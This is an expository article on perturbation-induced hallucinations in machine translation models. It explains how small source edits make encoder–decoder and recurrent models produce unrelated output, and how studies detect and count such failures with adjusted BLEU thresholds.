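# Perturbation-Induced Hallucinations in Machine Translation Models

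## How a translation model uses its source sentence, and what a perturbation-induced hallucination is

A perturbation-induced hallucination is a machine translation error caused by a small change to the source sentence, called a perturbation, such as dropping a few letters or inserting a word. The model translates the original sentence correctly, but for the changed sentence it produces text that has almost nothing to do with the source. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) provoked this failure by inserting a single token (a word or piece of a word), gave it its name, and described the outputs as "completely untethered from the source material". Later papers usually cite this work under the name of another of its authors, Katherine Lee.

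Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) give a clear example of a perturbation-induced hallucination in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They gave an English–Chinese model a short passage about Republicans Abroad, a group for American Republicans living outside the United States. The passage said that the group is not running a similar election and will have no delegates at the convention, and that recent elections have shown the value of each vote. The model translated it well. Xu and colleagues then deleted letters at random, so that five of the twenty-five words lost one letter each. The passage now began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", which is still easy to understand. But the model produced a Chinese sentence about administrators who "have the right to retain or delete any content in the comments", with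 no mention of the election, the convention or the votes.

The model was capable. Xu and colleagues had trained it on 18 million sentence pairs, and it scored close to the most comparable published system on a standard news test. How five missing letters can make it fail depends on how such a model processes a source sentence and generates a translation.

### Tokens, encoder and decoder

Translation models work on tokens. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) introduced the usual way of making them, which adapts a compression algorithm called byte pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, for a fixed number of steps. In the paper's toy example, the training text contains only the words "low", "lowest", "newer"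 and "wider". The procedure learns to join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and it also learns the ending "er". It therefore splits the unseen word "lower" into two tokens, "low" and "er". On real text, frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. Xu and colleagues used 32,000 joining steps for each language. Because the tokens depend on exact spelling, a missing letter can give the model a quite different sequence.

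The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors to the encoder. This is the part of the network that processes the source sentence, the sentence to be translated. The decoder is the part that writes the translation. In the first neural systems the encoder squeezed the whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and quality fell off sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for every position in the source instead. Each of these vectors carries information about the whole sentence, with most of the emphasis on the words around its own position. Before writing word number $i$, the decoder forms a weighted average of them:

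$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the encoder's vector for source position $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. This weighting is called attention, and the network learns it along with the rest of the model. When the model of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the words come in reverse order, it weighted "Area" most heavily first, then "Economic", then "European".

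*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network in which information moves between positions almost entirely through attention. Every position in the encoder attends to every other position in the source. The decoder attends to what it has already written and, in a separate step in each layer, to the encoder's output. That separate step is the decoder's only access to the source sentence. Most of the experiments on perturbation-induced hallucination used Transformers of this design, including the one in which the translation left out the Republicans.

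Most large language models have no encoder. Peters and Martins (2024) explain in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* that the source sentence becomes part of the text that the decoder continues. The older encoder–decoder design is still in use. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, includes both a language model tuned directly for translation and an encoder–decoder Transformer built from a language model.

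### Why the output can be fluent and wrong

Both designs write the translation one token at a time. Let $x$ be the source sentence and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ a possible translation of $T$ tokens. The model assigns it the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the source sentence and the tokens already written (the prefix). The prefix alone greatly narrows the likely next tokens. For example, after "administrators have the right to", English text almost always continues with a verb, and "delete" is a fair guess whatever the source was about.

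Now suppose that for some unusual $x$ the factors hardly depend on what $x$ means, so that

$$p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\approx p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The product is then roughly $p(y)$, the probability of $y$ as text in the target language. Any well-formed sentence on a common subject can score highly, even if it is unrelated to the source, because fluency requires only that each token fit the ones before it. The formula sets no minimum for the influence of $x$. Training pushes the model to use the source, because the source usually helps to predict the next token of a human translation, but it does so only for the sentences in the training data.

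A translation that starts badly also tends to continue badly. During training the decoder continues prefixes written by human translators, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect of a wrong prefix. They divided each prediction of an English–French Transformer into a share due to the source and a share due to the prefix, and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs. In ordinary translation the source share declines as the output gets longer. When they made the decoder continue the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source share dropped sharply at every later position, even if that beginning was a single token. Their result fits an older description of the failure, in which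 "the decoder ignores context from the encoder and samples from its language mode". In an experiment in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), a model given a meaningless token in its prefix also produced hallucinations to which the source tokens contributed very little.

Both of those experiments changed the output side. Xu and colleagues instead changed the source and let the model generate its own prefix. They found the source share slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, by about 0.1. In the hallucinations, however, that share came mostly from a few source tokens, which stayed much the same from step to step. "Ignoring the source" is therefore imprecise, because the encoder's output can still affect the predictions while conveying very little of the sentence's meaning. The resulting text is just as detached from the source.

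The formula gives a probability for every possible translation, but there are far too many to check, so the system needs a search procedure. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines greedy decoding as taking the most probable token at each step until the model produces an end-of-sentence marker. Greedy decoding never revises a choice, so it can miss a sentence that starts with a less likely token but is more probable as a whole, as the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) illustrates. Beam search keeps a small number of partial translations, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and discards all but the most probable few. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), an early neural translation paper, keeping two partial translations gave most of the benefit, and Xu and colleagues kept four.

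Both procedures rely on the model's own probabilities and don't check the finished sentence against the source. If those probabilities no longer depend on the source, a better search will only find more probable unrelated text. Some current systems add a check. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have language models write a pool of candidate translations and judge them in pairs, then choose the final one by vote. Such a judge could in principle reject a candidate unrelated to the source, provided the pool also contains a sound one.

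### BLEU and COMET

BLEU, one of two automatic scores used throughout the research, measures how much a machine's output overlaps with a reference translation, a human translation used as the standard of comparison. As Papineni (2002) describes it in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, the score counts how many sequences of one to four words in the output also occur in the reference, averages the match rates, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. An output identical to the reference gets 1, and an output that shares no words with it gets 0, however fluent it is. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

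BLEU is crude because a good translation may use different words from the reference. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a metric that is designed to compare meaning. A pretrained multilingual network converts the source, the machine's output and the reference into vectors, and a model trained on human ratings compares the vectors to produce a score. Rei and colleagues tested the metric on pairs of English–Chinese translations in which people had rated one higher. The correlations they reported, 0.235 for BLEU and 0.449 for the best version of COMET, imply that BLEU gave a higher score to the translation people preferred in about 62% of pairs, and COMET in about 72%.

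Hallucination researchers often use BLEU to compare two outputs of the same model, although it was not designed for this. BLEU is a crude measure, but that matters less here because a model's competent translations of two nearly identical sentences will normally share many words. An overlap close to zero is therefore a strong sign that something has gone badly wrong. It is weaker evidence for very short sentences, where one synonym can remove most of the overlap.

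### The definition, and two things it leaves out

The original translation is the model's output for the unchanged sentence, and the perturbed translation is its output for the changed sentence. A perturbation-induced hallucination is a perturbed translation that has almost nothing in common with an acceptable original translation. Researchers set numerical thresholds for "acceptable" and "almost nothing". The original must be acceptable because otherwise the count would include sentences that the model could not translate even before the change. Xu and colleagues also exclude outputs that merely copy the misspelled English, since a copy shares no words with a Chinese translation either.

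Fluency is not part of this definition. The Republicans Abroad output is fluent, but other perturbed translations repeat a phrase over and over, and Xu and colleagues analyse these as a separate group.

Misspellings usually do milder damage than a hallucination. Peters and Martins swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words in a test set and measured the fall in COMET score, on a scale of 0 to 100. The fitted loss if every word contained a swap was about 71 points for an older English–French model and about 4 for GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. These averages don't distinguish a model that gets one word wrong in every sentence from one that hallucinates on a minority of sentences, since both could lose the same number of points.

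Telling these apart requires reading individual outputs. In a separate test on unaltered text, Xu and colleagues had bilingual annotators sort 408 English–Chinese translations, most of them chosen because automatic scores suggested problems. The annotators marked 111 as detached hallucinations, meaning that large parts had no relation to the source. Only this category matches the Republicans Abroad example. Of the rest, 154 were faithful, 80 were incomplete, 58 had a few unfaithful phrases in an otherwise faithful text, and 5 were incomprehensible, though their phrases could still be matched to the source.

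Language models have made the milder errors harder to spot. Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, give an example in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026). An English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming the country, but the Dutch output named it as North Korea. This invention could be serious for the client, but the rest of the sentence is translated correctly. If a perturbation had caused it, the output would still overlap heavily with the original translation, so the definition would not cover it.

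The definition also leaves out hallucinations that occur without any perturbation. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) distinguish hallucinations under perturbation, where changing a sentence drastically changes its translation, from natural hallucinations, where the translation of an unaltered sentence is severely inadequate. They divide natural hallucinations into detached ones, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, and oscillatory ones, which repeat the same word sequences. In their detached example, the translation of a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections included "blood alone moves the wheel of history". In their oscillatory example, a sentence about a factory reaching an output of 30 million pizzas became a string of near-repetitions about the United States. Both outputs came from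 models that Raunak and colleagues trained for experiments on faulty training data.

Natural hallucinations and hallucinations under perturbation differ in how they are identified, and the outputs themselves may look the same. In Xu and colleagues' example of a natural hallucination, their German–English model turned an all-capitals German sentence about the right to choose one's profession into nonsense about privacy and "extraining standards". If the researchers had capitalized the sentence themselves, and the model had translated the lower-case version well, the same output would have counted as a hallucination under perturbation. A user's typing error is also a borderline case. In an experiment the category is clear, because the researcher makes the change and has both translations to compare.

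## The 2018 experiment with a single inserted token

Katherine Lee, Orhan Firat, Ashish Agarwal, Clara Wong-Fannjiang and David Sussillo, a group at Google, ran the first experiment of this kind in 2018. Users had already noticed that typing the same word many times into a commercial translation system occasionally produced a strange, unrelated sentence, and Vice, a news site, had published an example. The group showed that adding one token to an ordinary sentence could have a similar effect. They considered this a problem partly because such outputs damage users' trust and partly because a simple search can find them.

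The group presented the work on 8 December 2018 at IRASL, a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The workshop reviewed its papers but published no official proceedings, according to its web page, *Panel Questions*. The group also submitted the paper to the 2019 edition of ICLR, another leading conference. ICLR rejected it after reviewers gave it scores of 6, 4 and 7, according to *ICLR2019 OpenReviewData*, a table of that year's submissions. The decision was close, since the conference accepted another paper with the same three scores.

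The paper's abstract gives no rates. The figures below come second-hand from *Hallucination*, an online summary of the research, and the summary contradicts itself on one point.

### The model and the inserted tokens

The main experiments used a recurrent network, a design that the Transformer has since largely replaced. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running state, a vector that it updates at every step:

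$$s_t=F(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current token and $s_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous one. The group used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, whose gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. The encoder had one layer that read the sentence in both directions. The decoder had two layers that ran from left to right, and attention connected it to the encoder.

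The model was a small relative of GNMT, which had replaced Google's older phrase-based translation system over the preceding few years. The experiment therefore tested a type of model that many people were using, though not the production system itself.

In such an encoder, inserting a single token changes, at least slightly, every vector the decoder can attend to. The network carries the token's influence into the state at every later position when it processes the input forwards, and into the state at every earlier position when it processes the input backwards.

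The model translated German into English, and the test sentences came from the 2016 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. In *Hallucination*, the group first translated every sentence unchanged and discarded those with poor translations. They then inserted one token into each remaining sentence, translated it again, and compared the two translations. They counted a hallucination if the overlap, measured with an adjusted version of BLEU, was close to zero.

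The researchers used four types of token: the 100 most common, the 100 least common, 100 chosen at random from the rest, and punctuation marks. They inserted a token at the beginning of each sentence, at the end, just before the last token, or at a random place in the middle. Using every combination would produce more than 1,200 altered versions of each sentence.

Most of these changes are mild. In an invented example, the German sentence "Der Minister eröffnet morgen die neue Brücke." ("The minister will open the new bridge tomorrow.") might become "und Der Minister eröffnet morgen die neue Brücke." after a common word is inserted at the beginning. The stray "and" is a little odd, but no human translator would have trouble with it.

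Some insertions change the meaning. "Nicht" ("not") is one of the most frequent words in German, and placing it just before the full stop gives a correct sentence that says the minister will *not* open the bridge. A good model should translate this sentence differently, but the new translation would still mention the minister, the bridge and tomorrow, so the test would not count it as a hallucination. The near-zero threshold therefore lets the researchers insert tokens automatically without checking how each one affects the meaning.

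### Four kinds of failed output

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the failed translations into four kinds. The outputs below are again invented, and continue the example of the minister and the bridge:

- Grammatical text with no relation to the source, such as "The hotel offers free parking for all guests."
- Ungrammatical text that keeps repeating itself, such as "the city of the city of the city of the".
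- Text that stays largely in the source language, such as "Der Minister eröffnet morgen die".
- Text that jumps to the end of the sequence, such as a lone full stop.

Only the first kind is likely to deceive a reader, because anyone who receives German instead of English, or a lone full stop, knows at once that the translation has failed. *Hallucination* does not break down its rates by kind, so the share of fluent, misleading text is unknown. This makes the rates hard to compare with those of later studies. Xu and colleagues, for instance, excluded outputs that merely copy the source, which make up most of the third kind here.

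The four kinds may also have different causes. A model that copies the German source is still using it closely but has stopped translating it. A model that writes about hotel parking has lost the content of the source but still produces good English. Repetition could come from the decoder alone, if its own recent output pushes it back to the same words. A single combined rate can't show which of the four kinds a remedy has reduced.

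### How often the model failed

*Hallucination* reports that Agarwal and colleagues could make the model hallucinate on 73% of the test sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A sentence counts if any of the inserted tokens caused a hallucination, so the chance that one random insertion would cause one may be far smaller.

Greedy decoding and beam search use the same probabilities, so their different results mean that, for a substantial number of sentences, the probability given the altered source must still have been higher for a translation related to the original one than for the hallucination. Greedy decoding missed that translation because of an early wrong choice. For example, "The" and "In" might be almost equally likely as the first word. If the inserted token makes "In" slightly more likely, greedy decoding has to continue from there, while beam search keeps both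 beginnings and can drop the worse one later.

But a wrong early choice can't be the whole explanation, since nearly half of the sentences still failed with beam search. The drop of 25 points may also overstate the benefit of beam search, because under this measure an output stops counting as a hallucination once it shares a few words with the original translation, even if it is still bad.

The group also trained versions with 512 and 1,024 units in the recurrent state, and with 16,000 and 32,000 byte pair encoding steps, which set the vocabulary size. Of all these changes, *Hallucination* reports that only beam search and the largest vocabulary significantly lowered the average rate. A larger recurrent state made no clear difference.

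It is unclear why a larger vocabulary helped. A model with a larger vocabulary splits fewer words into pieces, so each sentence has fewer tokens and each token carries more meaning. That might make a stray token easier to ignore. But the vocabulary also determines which tokens the researchers insert. The 100 least common tokens may be word fragments in a small vocabulary and whole words or names in a larger one. If the group drew up a new list for each vocabulary, it tested the models with somewhat different tokens.

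### The small Transformer

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a tiny Transformer from the software library Tensor2Tensor. It had two layers, four attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers, while the standard Transformer of 2017 had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The tiny model reached a BLEU score of 17.5 with greedy decoding, a little below the recurrent models, and hallucinated on average 15% of the time.

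So a slightly worse translator was much less fragile, which separates robustness from ordinary translation quality. Some of the gap could come from the test's first step. A weaker model translates fewer sentences acceptably, and those are probably the easier ones, which may also be harder to break. But the BLEU scores are so close that this selection effect is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 73% and 15%.

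Size is not a convincing explanation either, because making the recurrent network larger had no clear effect on its hallucination rate. The obvious remaining difference is the architecture. In a Transformer, an inserted token can still influence every other position, but it does so through attention weights, which the network can learn to set close to zero. A recurrent encoder has to pass the token through its running state. This difference fits the result, but a comparison of two models that differ in so many ways can't confirm that it is the cause.

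### Which tokens and positions did most damage

Accounts differ on which insertion position is most likely to cause a hallucination. *Hallucination* reports that, for the main recurrent model, a token at the beginning of the sentence caused the fewest hallucinations, but the same summary later describes a common token at the beginning as the most reliable way to cause one. Raunak and colleagues also understood the 2018 paper to mean that the beginning was the most effective position.

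Both statements could be accurate if they refer to different models. The first describes a chart of the main model, and the second follows a chart of models that the group had trained on altered sentences. The second may also refer only to a common token inserted at the beginning, while the first averages over all tokens in that position. The later paper's agreement makes the beginning the better guess for the most effective position, but the question remains unsettled.

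In a bidirectional encoder, a token inserted at the beginning disturbs the whole forward reading, and one at the end disturbs the whole backward reading, so the two should affect the encoder to a similar extent. The decoder, however, writes its first word while attending mostly to the beginning of the source, at least for languages with similar word order. An inserted token there could corrupt the first word, and every later word depends on it.

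It is also surprising that common tokens appeared to do more harm than rare ones, since the model sees rare tokens in few training sentences and has little chance to learn good vectors for them. A later paper, *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022), did find that an unknown token does more harm than a common one, and that the harm decreases the later the token appears. One possible explanation for the 2018 result, which the group did not test, is that a common word such as "und" at the beginning strongly indicates how the sentence will continue, while a rare fragment does not.

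### The remedies

Agarwal and colleagues tried several ways to make the recurrent model more robust. Of the changes to the main model, data augmentation gave the lowest hallucination rate, and they highlight it in the abstract as a significant improvement. They inserted a token into a copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set, and trained the model on both versions. When an altered copy is paired with the original human translation, the model gets a better training score by ignoring the extra token.

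The group found that the protection depended on the types of token inserted in the training examples and on their positions. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to ignore certain insertions rather than becoming stable in general. A developer who wants protection against misspellings or missing words would presumably have to add those to the training data too.

If the inserted token is "nicht" and the human translation stays the same, this kind of augmentation also trains the model to overlook a negation. A few such training pairs among millions would probably do little harm, but the hallucination rate wouldn't reflect any harm they did, because a translation that drops a "not" still overlaps almost completely with the correct one.

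Two of the other remedies are standard ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero at each training step, in this case 10% of them in the feed-forward layers, so that the network can't depend on any single value. An L2 penalty adds the squares of the network's weights to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

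$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the human translation, and the second is small when the weights $w_k$ are small. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Agarwal and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.0001 and 0.00001.

They tried the L2 penalty separately on the token vectors, on the recurrent weights, and on all the weights together. On the token vectors, it limits how large any one vector can become, and so how much an inserted token can affect the rest of the network. On the recurrent weights, it limits how strongly one state can affect the next. *Hallucination* reports no separate rates for dropout or for any of the L2 penalties, only that none of them did as well as data augmentation.

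The last two remedies changed how the decoder's state evolves. In one, the group tied the decoder's initial state to the last step of the encoder, so that the decoder began with a summary of the source sentence. There is no separate hallucination rate for this change either. In the other, they replaced the LSTM with a "chaos-free" network, and the hallucination rate rose significantly. Both remedies came from a hypothesis about the cause of the hallucinations, and this increase is the most direct evidence against it.

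### The decoder-instability hypothesis

Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the decoder was unstable, meaning that a small difference in its state could grow as it wrote the translation. Suppose the inserted token shifts the decoder's state by a small amount $\delta_0$. After $T$ steps the shift is approximately

$$\delta_T\approx J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta_0$$

where each matrix $J_t$ describes how the state at step $t$ responds to a small change in the state before it. If every step enlarges the shift by 20%, it is about 38 times larger after 20 tokens. If every step shrinks it by 20%, only about 1% is left. In the first case, two nearly identical source sentences can lead the decoder into completely different states, and so to completely different translations. Systems that keep amplifying small differences in this way, while their states stay within limits, are called chaotic.

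A difference can also grow through the decoder's choice of words. The decoder chooses a single word at each step and receives it as input for the next. A tiny shift can lower a word's probability from 51% to 49%, and the decoder then writes a different word and continues from it. This can happen even if the decoder's state is stable. Beam search can repair this kind of error.

In networks that hallucinated, the group found signs of trouble in measures of the decoder's stability, as the hypothesis predicts, and in the attention matrix. This matrix has a row for each word of the translation and a column for each source token, and it records how much weight the decoder gave each source token when producing each word. For a good translation between related languages, the large weights tend to follow a rough diagonal, with detours where the word order differs. A clear departure from this pattern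 is a sign that the decoder is no longer working through the source sentence.

Neither sign shows what caused the failure. If a decoder has begun generating a sentence about hotel parking and no source token corresponds to "parking", the attention weights will look abnormal whatever started the problem. An unusual state could also result from generating unusual text. To show that instability is the cause, the researchers needed to remove it and see whether the hallucinations stopped.

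The chaos-free network was such a test. In an LSTM, the new content at each step is

$$\tanh(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b)$$

The matrix $U$ feeds every unit of the previous output $h_{t-1}$ back into every unit of the new content, and this feedback can amplify small differences. The chaos-free network leaves it out. Its update is

$$h_t=\theta_t\odot\tanh(h_{t-1})+\eta_t\odot\tanh(Wx_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the input stops, the second term is zero. The first term shrinks at every step, because $\tanh(h)$ is never larger in size than $h$ and the gate reduces it further. The state therefore fades to zero and can't behave chaotically on its own.

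This network had more hallucinations, although it should have had fewer if chaos in the recurrent state were their main cause. The result counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, but the test did not isolate the effect of chaos. Removing the feedback also removes some of the network's ability to combine and remember information, so the new model may have used the source less well for reasons unrelated to chaos. And the mathematical guarantee applies when there is no input. During translation the decoder receives a new word and a new attention average at every step, and an inserted token can still affect it through both.

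The small Transformer has no recurrent state, yet it still hallucinated 15% of the time. Chaos in a recurrent state therefore can't be necessary for the failure, although it might explain why the recurrent models failed much more often. The second kind of amplification remains possible in a Transformer, because it feeds its own output words back into the decoder.

Data augmentation reduced hallucinations, but this doesn't show whether training on altered sentences taught the encoder to filter out the extra token or the decoder to recover from it, since either would lower the rate. Raunak and colleagues later described attempts to find a solution based on decoder instability as inconclusive, and proposed an explanation based on which training sentences a model has memorised.

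One of Raunak and colleagues' own experiments still gives some support to the idea that an unstable decoder causes repetitive output. They added 21,000 false sentence pairs to a German–English training set of 160,000 pairs. In one version, the false pairs consisted of 21 source sentences, each paired with 1,000 different, unrelated translations. The decoder had to produce many different outputs from the same input, which encourages instability. According to *Hallucination*, the resulting Transformer produced a very high share of repetitive output on those 21 sentences. Nobody had altered the sentences at the time of translation, and training data this contradictory is extreme, but the result suggests that an unstable decoder is a better explanation for repetitive text than for fluent text on the wrong subject.

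The decoder can also cause hallucinations without being chaotic. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift* (2020) examined exposure bias, the decoder's lack of training in continuing its own prefixes. In one experiment, the researchers trained Transformers on medical texts and tested them on medical texts and four other subject areas. After ordinary training, they continued with minimum risk training, in which the model generates its own translations and learns to favour those that score well against the human one, so the decoder also trains on its own mistakes. They concluded that exposure bias is partly responsible for hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects. On this account, one bad word is enough to cause a hallucination if the decoder has never learned to recover from it, even without exponential growth of small differences. The study used unaltered sentences, so it doesn't show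 how much of the 73% exposure bias would explain.

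## How a hallucination is identified and counted

Most studies of perturbation-induced hallucinations rely on some version of the test that Agarwal and colleagues devised for the 2018 experiment. It needs source sentences with reference translations, a way of altering the sentences, and a score $s$ for the overlap between two texts. For each sentence, the researchers do the following:

1. Translate the source sentence $x$. The result is the original translation $y'$.
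2. Compare $y'$ with the reference translation $y$, and drop the sentence unless the overlap is above a quality threshold $a$.
3. Alter the source sentence and translate it again. The result is the perturbed translation $\tilde{y}$.
4. Compare $\tilde{y}$ with $y'$, and count a hallucination if the overlap is below a much lower overlap threshold $b$.

They repeat steps 3 and 4 for every alteration they want to try. An alteration causes a hallucination, by this test, if

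$$s(y',y)>a\quad\text{and}\quad s(\tilde{y},y')<b$$

Step 4 uses the model's own earlier output because a human translator may have worded the sentence quite differently.

The quality threshold also protects against faulty references. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) flags the translation of an unaltered sentence as a natural hallucination if its overlap with the reference is below 0.01. If the reference belongs to a different sentence, which happens in training data collected from the web, this rule flags even a good translation. The test for perturbation-induced hallucinations would drop that sentence at step 2.

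### Adjusted BLEU, worked by hand

Ordinary BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so the whole score is zero if any rate is zero. This is a serious problem when scoring a single sentence, because even a good translation may not share four consecutive words with the reference. It rarely affects the score for a whole test set, because BLEU adds up the matches in all the sentences before calculating each rate, as *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* explains.

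Agarwal and colleagues therefore used an adjusted BLEU. According to *Hallucination*, it gives single words a weight of 1.0 and word pairs a weight of 0.8, and ignores longer sequences. If these weights go into the usual BLEU formula, the score is

$$s=B\cdot p_1^{1.0}\cdot p_2^{0.8}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the other text, $p_2$ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and $B$ is a penalty that equals 1 unless the output is too short.

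Take the invented sentence about the minister and the bridge again. Suppose the reference is "Tomorrow the minister opens the new bridge." and the model writes "The minister will open the new bridge tomorrow." Ignoring capitals and counting the full stop as a word, the output has nine words, and all but "will" and "open" occur in the reference. Of its eight pairs, three occur there: "the minister", "the new" and "new bridge". The score is

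$$s(y',y)=\tfrac{7}{9}\times\left(\tfrac{3}{8}\right)^{0.8}\approx 0.35$$

This is well above the 2018 quality threshold of 0.09, so the sentence stays in the test. Ordinary BLEU would give the same correct translation a zero because no four consecutive words match.

Now suppose that an inserted token makes the model write "The hotel offers free parking for all guests." This output shares "the" and the full stop with the original translation, but no pair:

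$$s(\tilde{y},y')=\tfrac{2}{9}\times 0^{0.8}=0$$

The score is below the overlap threshold of 0.01, so the translation counts as a hallucination. If the inserted token had been "nicht" and the model had correctly added "not", the score would have been about 0.74.

The result for the hotel sentence depends on whether the software uses smoothing, as many programs do. Smoothing replaces a match count of zero with a small value. If that value is half a match, the share of matching pairs becomes 1/16 and the score rises to 0.024, so the test would miss an obvious hallucination. Smoothing has less effect on longer sentences, where half a match is a smaller share of the total.

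If words and pairs match at the same rate, an output scores 0.09 when about 26% of each match and 0.01 when about 8% do. But without smoothing or a length penalty, one shared pair lifts any output of up to 19 words above 0.01. For sentences of ordinary length, the 0.01 test is therefore nearly equivalent to checking whether the two translations share any two neighbouring words.

### Different versions of the test

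Later studies kept the test's structure but changed the scores and thresholds. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* to compare several models on 31 languages. They measured overlap with spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts word pieces and so treats languages with different writing systems more evenly. The table converts BLEU and spBLEU scores from the 100-point scale to fractions of 1.

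| Study | Score | Original translation | Perturbed translation | Perturbed translation compared with | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | adjusted BLEU | above 0.09 | 0.01 or lower | original translation | none |
| Raunak and colleagues | adjusted BLEU | above 0.09 | below 0.01 | original translation | insertions at the beginning only |
| Xu and colleagues | BLEU | above 0.3 | below 0.03 | original translation | copies of the source excluded |
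| *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* | BLEU | at least 0.20 | at most 0.03 | unclear | alters the translation's prefix, not the source |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | spBLEU | above 0.09 | below 0.03 | probably the reference | best-translated fifth of sentences only |

Raunak and colleagues and Guerreiro and colleagues both set a threshold of 0.09, but the thresholds are hard to compare because they apply to different scores. A sentence could be included in one study's results and excluded from another's. For example, the correct translation about the bridge easily passes the adjusted BLEU threshold, but its ordinary BLEU is zero without smoothing and about 0.24 if smoothing counts half a match for four-word sequences, where there are none. Xu and colleagues' rule would drop it either way.

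Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds by inspecting translations. Raunak and colleagues used the thresholds from the 2018 paper, but inserted each token before splitting the sentence into byte pair encoding tokens. They therefore always added a whole word, while the 2018 group could add part of one.

Studies do not always state clearly what they compare the perturbed translation with. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* describes the test only as measuring the BLEU score of the translation "with and without perturbation". Guerreiro and colleagues define a hallucination as a severe loss of translation quality and set a maximum "quality score" for the perturbed translation, which suggests that they compare it with a human reference translation. If so, their test is more likely to flag a sound translation that is worded differently from the reference.

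Their way of choosing sentences should reduce that risk. They kept only sentences that every model translated with an spBLEU above 9, ranked these by average score across the models, and took the top 20%. All the models come close to the human wording on these sentences, so there are probably few other natural ways to translate them. In their preprint, they left out Tamil because too few sentences qualified.

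This selection lets Guerreiro and colleagues compare all the models on the same sentences, but they acknowledge that it makes a model's hallucination rate depend partly on which other models are in the study. Adding a weak model would remove some sentences from the comparison, which could change the other models' rates even though those models stayed the same. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) follows their method to test two language models, LLaMA and Alpaca. Both studies include translation from English into Czech, but their Czech results may be based on different sentences.

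Keeping only well-translated sentences could also lower the rates, if those sentences are harder to break. Guerreiro and colleagues looked for such a link and found almost none. The correlation between the original translation's spBLEU and whether the model hallucinated was between −0.03 and −0.01 for every model. But a correlation with such a rare event has to be small. If $p$ is the share of cases that fail, and $d$ is the gap in average score between the failing cases and the others, measured in standard deviations, the correlation is

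$$r=d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The preprint reports a failure rate of roughly 0.1%. At that rate, the correlation would be only −0.03 even if the original translations of the failing sentences scored a full standard deviation below the rest. The failing sentences could therefore have had clearly worse original translations. The analysis also covered only the best-translated fifth of sentences, where scores vary less, so it can't show how a looser quality threshold would change the rates.

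Two other designs rely less on overlap. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* selected 200 sentences with a translation quality score of at least 85 and no unknown words, then inserted tokens into them. A group that studied deletions used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, then sorted the flagged translations by hand. The 0.1 threshold flags many translations that are bad but not hallucinated, which the sorting can remove.

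### What the test gets wrong

A perturbation-induced hallucination is supposed to be detached from its source, but the test never compares the translation with the source. It only detects that the translations from before and after the perturbation no longer have words in common, which may happen for several other reasons.

A correct translation can score low simply because its wording changed. For example, a model might translate the German "Vielen Dank." as "Thank you very much." and, after a stray token is added to the source, as "Many thanks." These translations share only the full stop, so their adjusted BLEU is zero without smoothing. This is much less likely in a long sentence, because the two translations would have to share no pair of adjacent words. Xu and colleagues used source sentences of 30 tokens to make the examples easier to compare, which also largely avoids this problem.

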